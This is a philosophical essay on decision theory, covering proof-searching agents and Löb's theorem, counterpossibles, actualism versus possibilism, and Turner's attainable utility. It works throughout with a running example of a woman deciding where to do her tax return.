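So far, this only describes what would follow if S had a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that S does have one. The theorem applies to any system of axioms strong enough for this kind of reasoning. If such a system proves "if there is a proof of S, then S", it also proves S. If the search goes on long enough, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes 5.

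The proof contains no mistake. The agent does get 5, and it is true, in the logician's sense of "if", that it gets 0 if it takes 10, because an "if" statement in that sense is true whenever its condition is false. It is equally true, for the same reason, that it gets a million if it takes 10. The agent needed to know what it would get by taking the ten-dollar bill, and the statement it proved doesn't establish that.

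The agent in the Newcomb example would not make this mistake, because it collects everything it can prove and chooses the action with the highest proven payoff. It would also find the short proof of "if I take 10, I get 10", so it would take 10 even if it had a proof of S, and the step from finding that proof to taking 5 would fail. But this works only if the correct proof is short enough to find. One commenter on the post thought the method would go wrong only in worlds so complicated that the proofs became too long, but real situations are usually that complicated.

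### A rule against proving the choice in advance

The problem arises because the agent can prove that it won't take 10. One fix is to add a rule that prevents this. Before comparing results, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take 5 and a proof that it won't take 10. If it finds either, it immediately takes the action it proved it won't take. Contributors to LessWrong called this "playing chicken with the universe".

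To see why it works, suppose the agent could prove "if I take 10, I get 0". It can also prove "if I take 10, I get 10", directly from the world's code. It can't get both 0 and 10, so the two statements prove that it won't take 10. If the agent found this proof, it would take 10, and its axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms prove only true statements, there is no proof that taking 10 yields 0. The agent has to search a little longer for proofs about its own action than for proofs about results, so that it catches any such combination. It is left with the correct figures and takes 10.

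The rule makes the program behave somewhat as the weak thesis requires. While the agent is choosing, nothing it has proved rules out any of its options. Levi wanted this so that a theory of rational choice would have options to reject, whereas here it stops the agent from drawing conclusions from a false "if" clause.

The repair requires sound axioms, and it can make useful information dangerous. Suppose an engineer adds "this car will not swerve into the wall" to a car's axioms. The car would then find a one-line proof that it won't swerve into the wall, and the rule would make it swerve.

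The rule also covers only proofs, while most practical systems would have to use probabilities. A reader of the post gave an example in which action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A faulty part of the agent assigns 99% probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and 99% to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Checking how often this part's confident statements were true would therefore find no errors. Making the agent occasionally choose an action at random would expose the fault, but a random action can be dangerous, for example at the edge of a cliff.

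The repaired agent proves "if I take 5, I get 5" and then correctly takes 10. But the same reader observed that there is no clear sense in which this proof shows what would have happened if the agent had taken 5. It shows only that the search found a certain theorem.

### Conditionals about the impossible

People rarely use "if" in the way these proofs do. "If I had taken the ten, I would have had nothing" is plainly false when said by someone who has just taken the five, even though she didn't take the ten. Philosophers call such sentences counterfactuals. An agent that knows its own program faces a further difficulty, because the program is a mathematical function, and a function's output for a given input could not have been different. "If this function had returned 10" is like "if 7 had been an even number". Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part is impossible a counterpossible.

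Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* examines functional decision theory, which seems to need counterpossibles. In this theory, an agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the same algorithm, so the theory recommends taking one box. Its proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

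Kocurek argues that most agents don't need one. "The woman's way of deciding" can mean whatever way of deciding she has, and she could have had a different one. If she considers what would happen if her way of deciding led her to the library, she is imagining something possible. The impossibility arises only if the phrase refers to one particular function and she is certain that this function describes her. Few people know that much about themselves, but an artificial agent with access to its source code might.

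Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved for such an agent. One worry is that supposing something impossible breaks the rules of probability. If an agent supposes that a statement and its negation are both true, each gets a probability of 1, though the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers that "not" may mean one thing in the agent's supposition and another in the theorist's rules. We can treat the agent as trying out a different interpretation of its words, while the theorist keeps the ordinary rules for describing what the agent then believes.

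This also suggests how an agent could find out which counterpossibles are true. It would consider reinterpretations that make the "if" part true, and check whether they make the rest true too. But even a few symbols can be reinterpreted in a great many ways, and Kocurek leaves it to context to determine which are reasonable. In the example of the two bills, a reasonable reinterpretation would change what the agent's program returns but not the payment rule, which gives the right answer of 10. A person sees at once that the payment rule should stay fixed, but a program would need to be told this or learn it.

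### Present and future choices

These difficulties concern the choice an agent is making now. Most defenders of the thesis accept that people can predict their later choices. Rabinowicz quotes Levi as saying that a person facing a sequence of choices may well have probabilities for what she will choose second if she takes a given option first. Levi thinks she can view her future choices as she views other people's. Spohn was at first inclined to extend the ban on prediction to future choices, but later restricted it to present ones.

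The betting argument could have applied to future acts too, because a bet on a future act also gives a person a reason to do it. Rabinowicz suggests imagining a bet that the person forgets as soon as she makes it, so that it can't affect what she does next week. This doesn't help with a choice she makes while betting, because she has no time to forget the bet.

A ban on predicting future choices would also make some ordinary planning impossible. In a game that Rabinowicz describes, X can stop immediately, which gives both players 9, or pass the move to Y. If Y stops, both get 0. If Y passes the move back, X chooses between 0 for both and 10 for both. Both players do best if they keep passing and X then chooses 10. But X should pass at the start only if X expects to choose 10 at the end. Even if Y is certain to pass the move back, X needs to be more than 90% confident of choosing 10, because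 at 90% the expected payoff from passing is 9, the same as from stopping immediately.

The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for some future choices. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, believing that he will make the same choice next Tuesday. Any probability he gave to choosing pizza next week would also apply to choosing it tonight, so the thesis rules out both. He could still predict that he will have pizza next week if he has it tonight.

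The woman's 0.1 has this conditional form, since it is her chance of carrying on at seven, eight and nine if she stays at home. Both Levi and his critics let her use it at six when she compares home with the library. If "finish the return at home" were itself one of her options at six, then on the strong thesis she could have no probability for it. But Levi also requires that a person be certain she would carry out an option if she chose it. The woman isn't certain she would finish the return at home, so by his standard finishing there is not yet an option for her at six, and she can predict whether she will do it.

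## Whether later choices count as options now

At six o'clock the woman can predict what she will do at eight, but it is less clear how she should use the prediction. She could plan around it, as she would plan around a power cut, which is what actualists in ethics recommend. Or she could set it aside, as possibilists recommend, because at eight it will be up to her whether she carries on.

### Professor Procrastinate

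Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He has the knowledge and the time, and the best thing he could do is accept and then write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, because if he declined, the editor could ask someone else.

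The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version of the case to the philosopher Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith. Its basic definitions of the two views are roughly these:

*Actualism: an agent ought to do A if and only if she can do A, and what would happen if she did A is better than what would happen if she did anything else instead.*

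*Possibilism: an agent ought to do A if and only if she can do A, and A is part of the best series of acts she can perform from then until the end of her life.*

According to actualism, Procrastinate ought to decline, because an adequate review by somebody else is better than no review. According to possibilism, he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the series in which he goes on to write the review.

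The two sides can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do, including that he is able to accept and write. They disagree about which of his abilities matter when he answers the invitation, so a better analysis of "can" would not end the dispute.

A summary of the debate, posted on the online philosophy archive PhilArchive, describes a man named Gifre who has a bag of cookies. It would be best for him to eat one cookie, second best to eat none, and worst to eat the whole bag and be sick. If he decided after the first cookie to put the bag away, he would stop. But he will decide to keep eating, whatever he resolves beforehand. If a resolution did work, there would be no dispute, because he could resolve to eat one cookie and then do so.

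### The tax return, ranked twice

The woman's choice at six has the same structure. If she kept working until she finished, she would get 100 at home and 90 at the library, so a possibilist tells her to stay at home. Given her record, she can expect 10 at home and 70 at the library, so an actualist tells her to go to the library.

The definition of actualism assumes there is a fact about what would happen, but the woman has only probabilities. An actualist can use expected values instead, as here. Some philosophers doubt that there could be such facts about free choices. *Probabilism* proposes an alternative to both views that leaves a free agent's future open.

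The possibilist's figures, like the planner's labels, don't depend on the woman's record at all.

### When the best plan ends badly

Possibilism can require an act that predictably leads to the worst result. Suppose the tax office charges 1,000 units for a late return. The expected value of staying at home falls to −890 (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1,000), and that of going to the library falls to −130. A possibilist must still tell the woman to stay at home, since she would owe nothing if she finished.

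Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to stay at home and finish, and a conditional obligation to go to the library if she isn't going to finish at home. People often have conditional obligations. Someone who has made a promise ought to keep it, but if he isn't going to, he ought at least to give warning. The woman's conditional obligation explains why the trip seems sensible. But she has to be somewhere at half past six, and she would be unwise to act on her unconditional obligation by staying at home.

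A similar objection concerns advice. A friend who knows Procrastinate well should surely tell him to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the possibilist Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This seems correct about the child, and perhaps about the woman's friend. But the woman is also advising herself. On Feldman's view, she would have to conclude that she ought to stay at home, and would then have to talk herself into leaving.

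Christopher Woodard argues that possibilism is especially hard to believe when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In his example, Smith would benefit from a trip, but she is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. This seems obviously relevant to whether she should buy one. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman replies that control is what matters, and that Smith has just as much control over whether she boards when a friend is waiting for her as when she is travelling for herself. His reply shows that possibilists can treat the two kinds of case alike, but it doesn't make their verdict about the ticket easier to accept. The tax return is the same kind of case as the ticket.

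### When a fault becomes an excuse

Actualism has the opposite problem. Procrastinate escapes an obligation to accept only because he is lazy, while a more diligent colleague would have to accept and do the work. In an extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer could easily kill nobody, but if he doesn't kill one person now, he will kill ten later. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person now.

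Actualists reply that accepting the invitation is part of both the best and the worst series of acts open to Procrastinate, and that if he accepted, he would go on to carry out the worst. They can also separate obligation from blame by saying that he is right to decline but deserves criticism for being someone who has to. This is fairly convincing in the case of the book review, but much less so in the case of the murderer.

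Possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer on giving, but he will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits the video games because he could still give tomorrow after playing them. Similarly, if the trip to the library had no downside for the woman, possibilists would not object to her staying at home, since she could finish in either place.

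Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they think Procrastinate has two obligations. If the question is whether to accept, one should compare accepting with declining, and he ought to decline. If the question is what to do over the coming weeks, one should compare whole courses of action, and he ought to accept and write the review. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that he would accept and not write, so he would have had no obligation to decline.

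Jackson and Pargetter have to give up the ordinary principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them, because they hold that he ought to accept and write but deny that he ought to accept. On their view, the woman would also have two instructions at six, "go to the library" and "stay at home and finish", and it isn't clear which she should follow.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, adds that their argument fails when what a person ought to do depends on her beliefs. The woman could finish at home, which would make it false that she would stop early. But she could not change what she believed at six, and given that belief she ought to have gone to the library.

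Daniel Immerman thinks that Professor Procrastinate's case leaves out how good or bad the various results would be. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, whether the professor should accept depends on this. This is plausible for the woman too. Ignoring her record lowers her expected value by 60 units when a late return is merely worthless, and by 760 when there is a fine.

### Plans that a present intention can secure

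Goldman helped found actualism, but a case she published in 1978 led her to revise it. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck, and she is about to change lanes without speeding up, which will disrupt the traffic. It would be best if she neither changed lanes nor sped up. Suppose we judge each choice by treating the other as settled. Then she shouldn't change lanes, because she isn't going to speed up, but she should speed up, because she is going to change lanes and speeding up would disrupt the traffic less. If she followed both judgments, she would drive into the back of the truck.

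Goldman concluded that an agent should not treat as settled anything she is deciding now. Later acts are different if no decision the agent makes now would control them. Douglas Portmore develops a view of this kind, called securitism, in *What Are Our Options?*, and other work. On his view, roughly, a plan is an option for an agent now only if it meets this condition:

*There are intentions she is able to form now, and beliefs and desires she could permissibly have, such that if she had them she would carry out the plan.*

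The agent ought to follow the best plan that meets the condition, and she may take any step in that plan. The word "permissibly" excludes plans that depend on irrational attitudes. Suppose that at two o'clock Doug can ensure that he eats a healthy dinner at six only by convincing himself, irrationally, that his life depends on it. The healthy dinner is then not yet an option for him.

If no decision Procrastinate could make today would get the review written, securitists agree with actualists that he should decline. But suppose he would write the review if he decided today to accept and write it, but he is in fact inclined to accept with no intention of writing it. A simple actualist tells him to decline, because if he accepted, he would not write the review. Since he can secure the review by changing his intention now, a securitist tells him to accept and write it.

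For the woman, the result depends on what a decision at six would achieve. If she made a firm decision to finish on each past evening at home, and still finished only one time in ten, she can't secure a finished return there, and the library is better. But perhaps she usually sits down without deciding anything, and a firm decision would raise her chance of finishing to 0.95. Staying at home with that decision would then be worth 95, which beats the library. We can't tell from her record alone which of these is true.

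Read strictly, Portmore's condition has the odd result that the woman's best option is to stay at home and watch television. She can't secure a finished return at the library either, since she fails there one time in five. If no plan that includes finishing counts as an option, going to the library loses her 10 units and achieves nothing. A securitist can avoid this result by ranking the intentions she could form according to expected value. "Go to the library and try to finish" is then worth 70, and "stay at home and try to finish" is worth 10.

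Securitism's verdict can also change over time. The philosopher Jacob Ross imagines Sally, a good person whom kidnappers are going to corrupt. Whatever she intends now, she will kill either one or two people in five years, though when the day comes she will still be able to avoid killing anyone. According to securitism, she ought now to plan on killing one person, but on the day she ought to kill nobody. Ross thinks it is true all along that she ought to kill nobody. Securitists can reply that a person should treat future acts she can't yet control as she would treat the acts of other people.

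The same change occurs in the woman's evening, where it seems harmless. At six, no decision she could make would ensure that she works four hours at home. If she is at her desk at eight anyway, she can ensure that she works another hour by deciding to, and by then she ought to.

### Options as decisions

Hedden holds that a person's options at any moment are all and only the decisions she can make then. Making a decision takes hardly any time, so her later conduct is one of an option's uncertain consequences, never part of the option. This fits the lesson he drew from Jane's creek, that a person should be able to tell what her options are. Even if Jane is wrong about whether she can ford the creek, she is unlikely to be wrong about whether she can decide to try.

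According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, you can't decide to do something if you believe that the decision would not lead you to do it. Hedden finds support for this in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone offers you a large sum to decide now that you will drink a toxin in an hour. The toxin would make you ill for a while, but you get the money for deciding, whether or not you drink it. Because you expect to change your mind before the hour is up, it seems you can't make the decision. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people can make decisions they don't expect to carry out. In her example, a prisoner on his way to interrogation decides not to betray his comrades, though he knows he will crack under torture.

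If Bratman is right, Procrastinate can't decide to accept and write. He can decide to accept and leave the writing open, to accept and not write, or to decline. Deciding to decline has the highest expected value, so that is what he ought to do. He has only one list of options, so he doesn't have the two conflicting obligations that Jackson and Pargetter assign him.

It is a little unclear whether the woman can decide to finish at home. She is 90% sure she would fail. If that counts as believing she would fail, then on Bratman's view she can't decide to finish, though she could still decide to stay in and make a start. If Anscombe is right, she can decide to finish, but the decision is worth only 10 because it has a one in ten chance of working. In both cases, deciding to go to the library is worth 70 and ranks first, provided she would really go.

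Hedden denies that this lets weak-willed people off too lightly. Someone who declines an invitation because he expects to procrastinate may have decided correctly and still deserve criticism for being unable to control his later conduct. If he isn't weak-willed but seems so because of past lapses, his past self deserves the criticism. If he had no good evidence that he would procrastinate, his mistake was believing that he would. He escapes all criticism only if his evidence was good but misleading and did not come from earlier failings. The woman's evidence is good, but it comes from many evenings when she gave up, so she does not escape all criticism.

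Koon objects that people can't always tell which decisions they are able to make. Hedden has answered that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone if an outside force would stop him from making the decision that looks best to him. Koon's man with savings is a counterexample. Suppose an imp who hates self-improvement will interfere with the man's brain if he is about to choose to invest. He can still choose between lottery tickets and the woodchipper, and choosing the woodchipper would be grossly irrational. So the demands of rationality still apply to him, and his options depend on an imp he has never heard of.

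Koon thinks every theory of options has this limitation, so it is no reason to prefer decisions to bodily actions. He proposes that options are combinations of small bodily movements, but his objection doesn't determine how far into the future an option can extend. At six the woman can move towards her desk or her coat. If a combination lasts only a moment, her options are much the same as on Hedden's view. If it can last four hours, finishing at home is an option again.

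The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also doubts that options are intentions. He points out that Hedden was wrong to think David Lewis counted everything an agent can do as an option. For Lewis, an option had to be something the agent can make happen at will, described in as much detail as her will controls. The woman can sit down at will, but actualists and possibilists would want to know whether something she does at six can make four hours of work happen at will.

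### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Economists encountered the problem when studying saving and spending. In the 1950s, Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change as a date approaches. In January, such a person may prefer to start saving in March, but when March comes she prefers to start in April. Economists call her naive if she makes the plan that looks best now and wrongly expects to follow it. They call her sophisticated if she foresees her change of mind and chooses the best of the plans she would follow. A sophisticated person may also restrict her later choices in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

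Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave a well-known numerical example in 1999. A worker who goes to the cinema every Saturday has to give up one of the next four Saturdays to write a report. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 units to 5, 8 and then 13. On each Saturday she counts that day's loss in full but later losses at half their size.

| Saturday | Cost of writing that day | Cost of waiting, as a naive person sees it | Cost of waiting, as a sophisticated person sees it |
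| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | she can't wait | she can't wait |

Each week, a naive worker expects to write the report the following Saturday, which always seems better than writing it now. She ends up writing it on the last Saturday and missing the best film. A sophisticated worker sees that she would also put it off on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday she therefore compares a loss of 5 now with half of a later loss of 13, and writes the report. Someone who gives present and future losses equal weight would do better still, writing it on the first Saturday at a loss of 3.

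Predicting oneself correctly can also do harm. Suppose the worker has no report to write but has a ticket for only one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. If she is naive, she intends to wait for the last film, but gives in on the third Saturday and gets 8. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore get her 8 a week later, which feels like 4, so she would take the 5. On the first Saturday, waiting would get her that 5 a week later, which feels like 2.5, so she takes the 3 and sees the worst film.

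Comparing whole plans can go wrong too, even for someone who always sticks to her plans. In an example from Schwarz, a person can go through a left-hand door and collect $7, or through a right-hand door into a room where she must take either a black box or a white box. A psychologist has predicted which box she would take in that room, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. She trusts the prediction but has no idea which box she would take. The plan "go right and take the black box" is worth $5 to her, as is the plan with the white box, so the left-hand door looks best. But if she went right, she could expect $10, because she would take whichever box the psychologist had predicted. Judging the right-hand door by what she would do therefore gives a higher value than judging it by the best plan she could follow.

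The distinction between naive and sophisticated planners is different from the one between possibilists and actualists, even though the choices match in this example. The woman would stay at home if she were naive, as a possibilist advises, and go to the library if she were sophisticated, as an actualist advises. But the naive woman stays at home because she has a false belief about how the evening will go, whereas a possibilist who advises her to stay may know that she will stop at eight. Better information would therefore change only the naive woman's choice, not the possibilist's advice.

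Edward McClennen defended a different response, called resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the best plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, even if another option then looks more attractive. If the woman were resolute, she would decide at six to finish at home, carry on at eight despite the television, and get the full 100. But she can't simply choose at six to be resolute. She should stay at home if a resolution would raise her chance of finishing there above 0.7. If she has made the same resolution on dozens of evenings and usually broken it, telling her to be resolute repeats the possibilist's advice.

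Binding oneself, by contrast, turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision, as Schwarz describes it. The trip to the library doesn't go that far, since the woman can leave whenever she likes. It is closer to the strategies that Heath and Anderson (2009) discuss in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*. They think that people's ways of overcoming procrastination extend the will beyond what they manage by effort alone. Leaving aside the trip's own drawbacks, it raises the expected value of the return to her from 10 to 80, so it would be worth making if those drawbacks came to less than 70.

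### Where to put the choice

In his essays on guilt and motivation, Nate Soares says he thinks most people are wrong about when they make their choices. Someone who plays the computer game Civilization until four in the morning tends to think he could have stopped after any turn, and feels terrible that he didn't. Soares says the real choice was whether to start the game. Similarly, he thinks a man who keeps shouting at an annoying acquaintance should leave the conversation five minutes earlier instead of trying to hold back at the last moment. Soares treats reading an engaging book as a single action that takes him between five and twenty hours, with no choices inside it, so he doesn't blame himself for failing to put the book down.

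Soares accepts that willpower occasionally works, but he thinks a plan to try harder will probably fail if trying harder failed last time. He recommends planning as though one had no willpower. For the woman, "stay at home" would then be a single action that leads to a finished return one time in ten. The second modeller in the opening example described her evening this way, which makes going to the library the better choice.

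The advice is good at six o'clock, particularly since people tend to be too optimistic about what they will get done, but it is less good at eight. Suppose she has stayed at home after all and half filled in the form. With the earlier hourly chance of 0.56, working until nine gives her a 56% chance of going on to finish, for an expected value of 56, while stopping is worth nothing. Even an actualist would tell her to keep going. If she thought she had had no choices since six, she would have no reason to consider continuing. Soares compares being unable to stop reading with being unable to cure Alzheimer's disease by snapping one's fingers, but the woman carries on at more than half of the points where she might stop.

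To find out where her choices are, she would need to know when her decisions change what she does afterwards. Her record so far is weak evidence of this, because she may go to the library only on evenings when she already feels like working, and the library itself may do little to help her finish. She could check by tossing a coin to decide where she works each time she has paperwork to do. If she still finished far more often at the library, the choice of place would matter as much as she thinks.

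She could test the later moments similarly, again using a coin to assign evenings at home. On some, she would decide firmly at six to finish. On others, her friend would ring every hour to ask whether she was going to carry on. If the decisions at six made no difference but the calls did, her effective choices would come at seven, eight and nine, when someone makes her stop and think. If the calls also raised her chance of finishing at home to the 0.8 she has at the library, staying in would be worth 80, and she would not need to make the trip.

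## Attainable utility: the best achievable or the predicted result

A possibilist values the woman's evening at 100, and an actualist values it at 70. Turner's theory of impact also needs a value for what she can attain.

### What makes an event feel important

In the comments on his LessWrong post *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner says people feel impacted when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. In one of his examples, someone in a maze wants only to reach a grey tile and then loses every way of getting there. She feels this as a setback only once she understands the maze well enough to realise what has happened.

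Some readers disagreed with Turner about which events produce the feeling. One, Slider, described a taxi driver whose passenger announces an address. The address determines everything the driver does next, so Slider thought it had a large impact on the driver. Turner replied that the driver has learned something, but his attainable utility hasn't changed. Another reader imagined finding out that a distant planet, whose inhabitants' joy and suffering exactly cancelled out, had blown up. This wouldn't change anything the reader could achieve, but the reader thought it would still feel like a big deal. Turner said it wouldn't feel that way to him.

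The theory is hard to test against examples like these. Turner reported that about twenty people recognised the intuitions he was describing when he showed them the opening posts, but he allowed that other people's minds might work differently. He also agreed with a reader that it is close to a tautology to say nothing is a big deal unless it affects our getting what we want.

Slider also asked how attainable utility differs from expected utility, since the two should be close for anyone who expects to do the best she can. The woman with the tax return doesn't expect to do her best, so for her the two could be far apart.

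### The value functions

Reinforcement learning has a precise way to state the difference. The on-policy value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state *s* if it follows a particular policy π:

*Vπ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s and following π*

Here E means the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor. If π is the policy the agent actually follows, Vπ is its predicted value.

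The action-value function Q gives the expected total if the agent takes a particular action *a* now and follows π afterwards:

*Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Vπ(s′), summed over the possible next states s′*

R is the immediate reward, and T is the probability of reaching each next state. Vπ(s) is the average of these action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action.

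The optimal value function gives the best-achievable value:

*V∗(s) = the largest Vπ(s) that any policy π can give*

Q∗ is the same as Qπ, except that the agent acts optimally after the first action.

We can apply all of these to the woman's evening at home, with 100 units for finishing, no discount, and the 0.56 chance each hour that she carries on. The table gives the values at each hour if she is still working then.

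| Time | Predicted value, Vπ | Value of working another hour, Qπ | Best-achievable value, V∗ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| six | 10 | 18 | 100 |
| seven | 18 | 31 | 100 |
| eight | 31 | 56 | 100 |
| nine | 56 | 100 | 100 |

At eight, for example, she works another hour with probability 0.56. That hour takes her to nine, where her predicted value is 56, so her predicted value at eight is 0.56 × 56, or about 31. V∗ is 100 throughout because the best policy never stops early.

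In notes to a later post in the series, Turner writes that the attainable utility people actually use seems to be an on-policy prediction. If they calculated it from what they "could" do, the result would be closer to an optimal value function. He offers this as a description of how people feel and doesn't claim that they ought to calculate it this way. When he discusses ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent is separate from its environment, he also uses "attainable utility" for V∗ itself.

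This account assumes that people have reasonable beliefs about what they will do and about how events will affect their later decisions. Turner says in the notes that nobody knows how to formalise that kind of reasoning, so he treats it as a black box.

The difference matters even in the tax example. The woman's predicted value at six is 70 only if she is going to the library. If she were as likely to stay in as to go, it would be 40, the average of 10 and 70. But on Levi's strong thesis, she can't assign a probability to going while she is still choosing, so she has an action value for each place but no predicted value for the evening as a whole. Her policy is also much less definite than the formula requires, since π specifies what she does in every state, including ones she has never been in. A real person has only a record of some past evenings and has to guess whether, say, a closed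 library would make her work harder at home.

### How news changes a value

Turner's notes identify felt impact with temporal-difference error, a quantity that many reinforcement-learning systems use to learn their value estimates. After each step, the system compares its earlier estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the new state:

*δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)*

A positive δ means things are going better than the system predicted, and a negative δ means they are going worse. If no reward arrives and there is no discount, δ is the change in value.

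Suppose the woman sits down at home at six, with a predicted value of 9.8. If she is still working at seven, her predicted value is 17.6, so δ is 7.7. If she has stopped, δ is −9.8. She keeps working with probability 0.56, so δ averages zero. Accurate predictions should have this property, because nobody can foresee that the next piece of news will be good or bad on balance.

If we put V∗ into the same formula instead, working for the first hour gives a δ of 0, because the best policy already included it, and stopping gives −100. If her feelings followed V∗, she would be crushingly disappointed on nine evenings in ten at home and feel nothing in particular on the tenth, when she finished. That seems unlikely for someone who has just finished her tax return at home, which she rarely manages. This is a reason to think Turner chose the right function, at least for people who know their own habits.

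Another difference is that removing an option can raise the predicted value but never V∗. A reader of Turner's post asked about a sad person who will mope and watch Netflix with probability 0.90 (worth 1), text an ex with probability 0.06 (worth −500), or work with probability 0.04 (worth 10). The predicted value is 0.9 − 30 + 0.4, or −28.7, while V∗, the best achievable value, is 10. If the phone battery dies and the probability of texting shifts to moping, the predicted value rises to about 1.4 and V∗ stays at 10.

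### The library closes

At six o'clock the woman hears that the library has closed early, so she will have to work at home. Her predicted value falls from 70 to 10, a temporal-difference error of −60. Her best-achievable value is 100 both before and after the news, because the best policy was already to finish at home.

It seems natural for the woman to be upset. Her friend might point out that she can still finish at home, but that is little comfort when she has so often tried and failed to work there. If she had a better record at home, the news would matter less. One reader quotes Turner as writing that the impact of a failed plan vanishes once a person notices that the new plan isn't so much worse. A disciplined person might curse the pipe and then realise that she has been spared the trip. V∗ is the same for both people, so it can't explain why the disciplined person shrugs and the woman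 doesn't.

How strongly the woman reacts should also depend on what she expected. If she thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the library would be closed, her predicted value beforehand was 67 (0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 10). Learning that it is closed lowers that value by 57, and learning that it is open raises it by 3.

### The fuller return is withdrawn

Now suppose the library is open and the tax office also offers a fuller return, which takes six hours, so she could just finish it by midnight. Its extra deductions would make it worth 160, compared with 100 for the ordinary return. She could fill it in, but she knows she never would. At six the tax office withdraws the fuller return. Her best-achievable value falls from 160 to 100, but her predicted value stays at 70 because she was going to the library to do the ordinary return.

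If her feelings followed V∗, this loss would upset her more than a merely worthless late return would upset someone who could expect only 50 from it. The predicted criterion implies that she won't care. It seems more likely that she would barely notice, since people often lose options of this kind, such as evening classes they were never going to take, without minding much.

But people are sometimes sorry to lose an option they never used. Many of these cases can be explained by people's tendency to expect more of themselves than they deliver, which the gym records suggest, though a defender of the "could" criterion might say that people feel the drop in V∗. On Turner's theory, felt impact depends on a person's beliefs, including mistaken ones. If the woman had believed there was a 20% chance that she would complete the fuller return, and had otherwise expected to go to the library, her predicted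 value would have been 88 (0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 70). She would then have felt a loss of 18 when the form disappeared, even though her real chance of completing it was zero.

It is harder to explain why someone would mind losing an option she is quite sure she would never use. A woman who has no wish to leave her home town might resent a law that forbids her to leave. Perhaps she wants the freedom to leave for its own sake, so the law directly lowers her predicted value. That explanation is plausible in this case, but a theory explains very little if it can add a new want whenever someone has an unexpected feeling.

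Regret does need V∗, or something near it, because it compares what someone got with the best they could have got. (In machine learning, "regret" is also the technical name for a gap of this kind.) If the woman stays at home and stops at eight, she may think at midnight that she could have had 100. But her regret isn't a response to any change in V∗ during the evening. When the tax office withdrew the fuller return, the gap between her best-achievable and predicted values fell from 90 to 30, so if regret were all she felt, the withdrawal would relieve her.

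So regret shows that people keep track of what they could have done, but it is only weak evidence against Turner's claim about how they react to news. The two events favour the predicted criterion, but only by assuming how people would probably feel, and it seems no one has tested that assumption by asking taxpayers.

### Between the best and the predicted

V∗ credits the woman with perfect self-control, and Vπ takes all her habits as given. Several definitions fall between them.

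One is the best policy within a limited class. Instead of taking the maximum over every policy, a modeller takes it over a class C of policies that seem realistic for the agent:

*V_C(s) = the largest Vπ(s) that any policy π in C can give*

If C contains every policy, this value is V∗, and if C contains only the agent's actual policy, it is Vπ. Suppose the woman can choose where to work but her habits in each place are fixed. C then has two policies, working at home, worth 10, and going to the library, worth 70, so her value over C is 70. Her predicted value is also 70 if she will go to the library. If she overrates her chances at home and is going to stay in, her predicted value is 10, but her value over C is still 70, because C includes going to the library whether or not she does it.

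The result depends on which policies the modeller includes in C. Suppose C also included policies that gave the agent a somewhat better hourly chance of carrying on at home. The library would still be the better place until that chance reached about 0.915, at which point she would finish with probability 0.7. The modeller therefore needs evidence about how much the agent can improve. Portmore's securitism can be read as a proposal for C, since it admits roughly the plans that the agent could secure by forming the right intentions now.

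Another approach assumes that the agent aims for the best policy but errs at a stated rate. If the woman always picks the right place but stops working by mistake in one hour out of ten, she finishes the work at home with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Home is then worth 66 and the library 56. This misrepresents her, because her lapses happen mostly at home. One could set separate error rates of 0.44 for home and 0.05 for the library, but those would just restate her actual policy.

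A more flexible version makes serious errors rarer than minor ones. In a common formula, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value for an agent that will go on erring in the same way, and τ sets how error-prone the agent is. With τ at 100 and a value of 0 for stopping, the woman carries on with probability 0.58 at six and 0.73 at nine, when she is one hour from the reward. She finishes at home about 18% of the time. If the same four hours of work were worth 160, she would finish about a third of the time. A planner like this responds to incentives, as Estlund noted unwilling people often do. But it would wrongly give the woman some chance of completing the fuller return for 160, which she would never do.

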